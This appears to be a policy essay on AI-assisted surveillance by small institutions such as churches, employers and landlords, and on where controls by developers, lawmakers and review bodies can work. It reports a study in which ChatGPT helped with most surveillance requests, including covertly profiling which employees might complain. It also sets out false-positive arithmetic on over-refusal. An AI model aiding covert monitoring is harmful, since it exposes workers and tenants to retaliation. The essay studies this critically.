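Anthropic's rules leave the widest gap for the employer. They require human review and disclosure when its model evaluates a worker's behaviour, but not for internal summaries and analysis that are not the final recommendation. If she reads a summary of complaints and then dismisses somebody, she has made the decision herself, and the worker may never learn that AI was involved. The ban on monitoring communications without consent would still apply, but she could comply by adding a consent clause to the employment contract, which a new employee who needs the job will probably sign.

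### Checks before and after

All four developers say they can act against customers who break the rules. Anthropic may warn them, slow down their access or close their accounts, and OpenAI lets people appeal. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes using automated systems and human review to find misuse. The policies give no figures for how often any of this happens. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) separately assesses whether developers disclose how they enforce their policies and how often they do so. Frequency matters more here, because a description of the method doesn't show whether a developer has ever closed a landlord's account.

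Checks on customers before they start are rarer. OpenAI used to require developers to register their apps and wait for approval. According to its changelog, it dropped the wait in October 2022 and the registration two weeks later, and switched to monitoring for violations. Services that give others direct access to its models still need approval, but not every app that uses the models does. Checking each app would have been slow and expensive, and most apps are harmless. But the change also removed the point at which OpenAI could have asked developers whom their apps would monitor.

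Microsoft still restricts some services to customers who register and are approved. Anthropic has verification programmes for customers who need adjusted safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences, but its policy lists none for customers who want to monitor people.

Developers pass their rules on to the businesses that build on their models. Anthropic's policy covers the end users of products that include Claude, and Microsoft makes its customers responsible for testing, human oversight and any legally required consent in their apps. Congregations that use Gloo's chat assistant are one example of downstream users. Schools get a little more protection from Anthropic's *K12 terms*, which only someone with the authority to do so may accept for a school. A teacher can still open a personal account, and educators already use unapproved software for much of their work.

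### Can the institution check the answers?

The argument for upstream control depends on small institutions being unable to check their tools, which is only partly true of the pastor. Suppose that 30 of his 300 members are drifting away, and that the assistant lists 40 members, 24 of them correctly. He can phone all 40 in a few evenings and find the 16 mistakes. These calls will not identify the six people the assistant missed, and if he also phoned 30 of the 260 members who were not on the list, he would on average find fewer than one of them. But he knows many of his members, and the mistakes do little harm.

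The employer has less chance of finding errors. If the assistant wrongly describes a worker's joke as a complaint, she can check only by reading the messages, which the summary was meant to save her from doing. The assistant also has no fixed threshold for her to adjust, and it may give a different answer if she asks again. She could require it to quote the message behind every claim, which would make checking much quicker. She needs no technical training to do this, but someone has to suggest it to her.

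Better guidance might therefore be enough for many institutions, and it could persuade some not to monitor at all. A 2022 review by the management researcher Daniel Ravid, reported in Scientific American, combined studies of more than 23,000 people and found no correlation between monitoring and performance. In another study, of freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, the best performers' productivity fell by nearly 20% when they were allowed to switch off monitoring software but weren't told why. It did not fall when they were told they had earned the choice through good work. A small employer could act on both findings without buying anything.

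It is hard to get guidance to people at the right moment. A school buying gun detection may look for advice during the purchase. An employer using an AI assistant can move from a harmless summary to a harmful one in a single sentence, with no reason to stop and read anything. Warnings don't always work either, as Kelso and colleagues found among educators who used unapproved software. Guidance is worth providing because it is cheap, but the best place to put it is in the assistant itself.

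The case for upstream control should start from the premise that small institutions usually do not check a system's results and often cannot measure how much it misses. This is a weaker claim than saying they cannot check, and it leaves room for training and for help from a parent body. It still justifies some upstream control when a mistake could make someone lose a home or a job.

### Can the law reach the user?

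Legal duties are hard to enforce against thousands of small deployers, and general AI systems make this harder. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines a related problem: how governments should regulate "downstream developers", those who fine-tune or otherwise modify another company's model. Such developers are numerous and varied. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Rules for all downstream developers could burden small firms most, and some developers might ignore the rules because they thought enforcement unlikely.

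The paper leaves out people who use a model as it is, such as the pastor. The landlord may fall within its broad definition of an AI developer if his program sends pictures to a model and organises the answers, since the definition includes "scaffolding", the software that structures a model's work. If 18,000 organisations are too many for a regulator to supervise closely, the people who only type requests are far too many.

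However, a law can work without a regulator visiting everybody. Illinois lets people sue over their own biometric data, and a landlord may obey a clear ban because he fears a lawsuit from one angry tenant. This argument is strong when people can see the monitoring. Tenants in Concord could see the devices on their ceilings and ask what they recorded. But the landlord's program adds no device, poster or contract to the building. His tenants saw the door camera years ago and have no reason to complain about it now.

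This premise therefore holds more firmly for general AI systems than for specialist tools. Laws that depend on complaints will catch some of the landlords who use their logs against tenants, but few of those who only keep them. That is a reason to add control upstream, but not to drop the duties on deployers, because a tenant who finds the log still needs a law to rely on.

### What a developer can see and do

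A specialist vendor often knows what its product is for, and one like Facewatch sees every alert across its network. When an employer asks a general AI system a question, the system's developer may not know that the user is an employer. The developer also does not know what the staff agreed to or whether someone is later dismissed.

For *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) typed 55 plainly worded requests related to surveillance into ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33, and it treated requests about cameras and other equipment as routine planning. When asked for a product that would covertly profile employees, it included a way to estimate who was likely to make a formal complaint. OpenAI could have recognised the problem from that request alone, without seeing any consequences.

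The 60% rate does not measure the share of all harmful requests that get through. The researchers revised their prompts after trying some out on ChatGPT, and some, such as a request for a plan for a large camera system, could come from a legitimate buyer. OpenAI has also released newer models since. But the study shows that a model's behaviour can differ greatly from the written policy. The researchers used the site without logging in, so there was no account to suspend.

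Developers do act on some cases. Hussain and Vincent cite OpenAI's report that in February 2025 it banned accounts it linked to China that had used ChatGPT to debug code for monitoring social media for human rights protests. The pastor's single spreadsheet would be much harder to detect than that sustained political operation, and much less important.

Stricter blocking could stop mostly harmless requests, because harmful ones are rare. Suppose a developer receives a million requests a day to analyse records about named people, and one in 1,000 is for covert monitoring. A filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 900 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones. About 11 of every 12 flagged requests would be harmless. They might come from a carer tracking her mother's medicines or a charity working out which volunteers need a rest.

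The harm a false alarm does depends on how the filter responds. If it closes the account, a charity may lose its records and be unable to work. If the assistant instead asks whether the people in the file know about the analysis, the 9,990 wrongly flagged users only have to read one extra sentence. Some of the 900 correctly flagged users would lie, but the pastor and the employer might stop to think. An assistant could also summarise a team's worries without saying who wrote what, unless the user gives a reason for needing names. These responses suit doubtful cases, and the developer can reserve refusals for requests that state a harmful purpose.

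Developers are therefore best placed to stop requests that reveal their purpose and to change what the model does by default. They will struggle to judge whether an employer has treated a worker fairly, because that depends on facts they never see.

### Models beyond the developer's reach

Open-weight models weaken the case further. A landlord who downloads one can run it without sending anything to its developer, and a developer can end a licence only if it knows that somebody has broken it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) compares the terms of several models. Meta's terms for Llama 4 provide for ending the licence of a user who breaks the rules, and DeepSeek's restrict some uses of personal data and automated systems. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the documents that accompany the models do not refer to it,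 and the models are released under Apache 2.0, which permits almost any use.

Supporters of upstream control can reply that small institutions are the least likely to use these models because they lack the technical skill, which is also why they struggle to check monitoring tools. A pastor who cannot set up a camera threshold will probably use the assistant on his phone. This is a good argument today, but coding agents weaken it, because a landlord can ask one to install and run the model for him. The agent's developer could refuse if the landlord explained the purpose, but a request to install a model that describes pictures would not look suspicious.

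Voluntary limits have a similar weakness even when no model is open. Flock Safety says it will not add face recognition to its cameras. Koebler (2026), in *Surveillance Finds a Way*, reports that another company, VIDIZMO, has offered police a way to export Flock footage to VIDIZMO's platform and search it for faces. Flock's rule still has some effect, since a police force has to find, buy and run a second product, which a homeowners' association might not bother to do. But a company that keeps to a limit can lose business to one that does not, so important limits should be legal duties for every vendor.

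Other companies stand between the developer and the user, including app stores and the sites that host models for download. Williams and colleagues list both in their account of the supply chain but do not propose rules for them. An app store could refuse an app that sells secret visitor logs to landlords, but it could not stop a landlord from making such an app for himself.

Upstream control can work for hosted assistants, which are the easiest general AI systems for a small institution to use, but it will miss people who run their own models. Its value depends on how many small institutions use hosted assistants and how many run their own models, and nobody seems to have counted them.

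### The price of watching deployers

A developer that wants to know whether a pastor is misusing attendance lists has to examine the lists. An automated filter would then process the members' names, and an employee of a company they have never heard of might read them. Checking the users themselves also intrudes on privacy. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the data Anthropic collects from these users include facial geometry, which Illinois law protects. A face check makes it harder for a banned user to return, but it collects sensitive data from people who may only have set off a false alarm.

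*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe et al., 2025) surveyed 100 practitioners about the records that organisations keep to make algorithms accountable. It argues that keeping such records changes how people work and can itself extend surveillance, and it reports evidence of employees resisting it. In the office chat example, proving that the employer used the summaries properly would require keeping her questions, the answers and the messages behind them, and that archive would be a more convenient record of her staff's complaints than the chat was.

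The risk applies mainly to controls that monitor users. A model can decline to match faces without a log of who asked, and a filter can keep text only when it finds something serious. Developers should prefer these limits where they work, and reserve human review of customers' files for severe cases.

The objection about power is harder to answer. If a few companies decide what every school, church and shop may do with AI, they can also change the rules, as OpenAI did when it stopped registering apps. They also make exceptions. Anthropic may adjust its restrictions for some government customers, and OpenAI can approve national security and police uses case by case. A state body with lawyers can negotiate such an exception, while a housing charity with two employees has to accept the standard terms, even if it has the better reason.

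Michele Molè, who studies employment law at the University of Groningen, told Scientific American that "we need more labor laws that target providers of technologies". Such laws would partly address this objection, because a legislature would set the limits and courts could review them, though the companies would still carry them out. The charity could challenge a wrong decision if it could appeal to somebody outside the company, such as a regulator or an ombudsman, but hearing thousands of small appeals would be expensive.

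For the companies they studied, Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for everyone and some duties on the original developers to reduce the risks from later modifications. They would add rules for selected downstream developers only where those developers could still raise risks to an unacceptable level. They warn that upstream rules alone might leave a regulator unable to step in when a developer's safeguards fail. The same division makes sense for monitoring by small institutions. The developer would limit what the tool can do, and the institution would remain answerable for what it did to people.

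### Comparing the remedies

Four remedies come up repeatedly, and they don't work equally well for specialist tools and general AI systems.

| Remedy | Who has to act | Specialist monitoring tools | General AI systems | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing pooled error data | Vendors, or a public body that tests products | Strong | Limited, because every user asks something different | Shows how often a tool is wrong, not how people use it |
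| Safe defaults | Vendors and developers | Strong | Strong for hosted assistants | A determined user can get round them |
| Bans by setting | Lawmakers | Strong where people can see the tool | Useful if the ban names the use | Secret breaches |
| Shared review bodies | Parent bodies, consortia or states | Strong | Useful if members share an account | The body may have interests of its own |

Pooled error data would help most with gun detectors and face recognition, since a single school or shop sees too few real events to measure how often a system misses one. A duty to publish evidence would be a clear improvement on the Evolv settlement, which only requires the company to have evidence for its claims. A general assistant has no single error rate, but a public body could still test common tasks by inventing 200 churches with known attendance patterns and counting how often each assistant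 named the wrong people. Developers could also publish how many monitoring requests they blocked and how many appeals succeeded.

Safe defaults are probably the best first step for both kinds of tool. Many of the institutions in the documented cases meant no harm and used the settings they received without knowing what those settings did. The staff in Concord did not realise that the monitors recorded motion, and keeping the motion log off until somebody chose to use it would have avoided millions of records. Assistants could similarly summarise groups before individuals and ask about consent when a file contains named people. Defaults work less well against a landlord who knows what he wants, but he has to bypass them deliberately, which makes it harder to plead ignorance later.

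Bans by setting need the fewest staff, and they reach further if they name the use instead of the technology. A ban on landlords keeping logs of tenants' visitors covers a notebook, a specialist product and a program that an agent wrote overnight. Bans also make the developer's job easier if they apply whether or not people consent, because the model can refuse without guessing what people agreed to. The developer would still have to know that the user was a school or a landlord. A school account shows this, but a personal account may not.

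Such a ban needs careful drafting, because a landlord may need to record contractors or keep out a tenant's violent former partner whom a court has barred. Exceptions for these cases would make the rule longer and harder to follow, so they should be few enough to fit on the page the landlord gives tenants with the lease.

A shared review body could oversee small institutions' use of AI assistants, much as a shared privacy specialist could oversee their cameras. A denomination might buy one account for all its churches, switch off picture matching and write a short list of acceptable requests. It could use totals to check whether one church was analysing far more personal records than the others, without reading the records. Small churches would have someone to ask and somewhere to send complaints. The denomination would also be able to see more of what its congregations do, so an outsider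 should decide what its leaders may see. Landlords have no parent body, but a landlords' association could offer something similar.

None of the four remedies covers a landlord who secretly runs an open-weight model on his laptop. The law can still reduce what he gains from it. His log of visitors is most useful when he sends a warning letter or asks a court to evict someone, and then he has to say how he knows who visited. A rule against evicting tenants on evidence from undisclosed monitoring would apply whatever software he used. It would not protect a tenant whose landlord only watches, or one who moves out after a threatening letter because she cannot afford a lawyer.
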